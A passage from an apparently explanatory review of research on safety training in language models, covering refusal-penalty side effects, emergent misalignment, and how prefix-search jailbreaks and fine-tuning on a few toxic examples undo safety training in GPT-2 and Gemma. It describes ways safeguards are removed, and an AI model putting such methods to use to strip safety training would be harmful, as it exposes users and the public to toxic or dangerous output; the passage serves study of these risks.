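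Before training, Mushtaq and colleagues compared how the models represent the different kinds of request. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction associated with safety requests overlapped with requests in all the other areas, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety requests. The side effects of training followed the same pattern, but with only two areas tested, the match is suggestive at best. The safety category was also broad, with 637 prompts from general tests such as StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, so some spread to other areas was to be expected.

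"Emergent misalignment" originally described models that became malicious on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. Here the researchers counted refusals, and a model that refuses less isn't necessarily malicious. The experiment shows that a penalty on refusals can have effects well beyond its target, as penalties on harmful answers did in the ripple-effect experiments. It doesn't itself show that penalising harmful answers damages behaviour elsewhere.

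### Hosted models and open weights

Whether a hidden ability matters depends on who can change the weights. If users can only send prompts to a hosted model, the ability does harm only when a prompt brings it out, so a low enough harmful mass on every prompt they might write would be sufficient, even if the knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger accept that resisting jailbreaks doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge, but they test for removal because jailbreak resistance is hard to measure and developers have overestimated it before.

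Prompts alone can sometimes undo a penalty. Sepahvand and colleagues searched automatically for text to put before the prompt, which raised the toxicity of the DPO-trained GPT-2 from 0.224 to 0.660, above the original model's 0.513. The same attack raised Gemma-2B's toxicity only from 0.244 to 0.269. The attack used the hidden states of both the trained model and the original, which users of a hosted model can't normally see, so these results probably overstate what such users could do.

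A low probability of harmful output at release protects much less when people can download the model or fine-tune it through the developer's service. They can retrain it on a few toxic examples or related facts, or penalise its refusals, which requires no harmful text. With the weights, they can also amplify a handful of neurons. Training that targets internal representations isn't necessarily safer. For example, fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the toxicity score of a GPT-2 model trained with Circuit Breaker from 0.332 to 0.678, higher than before any safety training. A model that had completely lost some dangerous knowledge could still relearn it, but the attacker would have to supply all of that knowledge instead of a few examples that bring it back.
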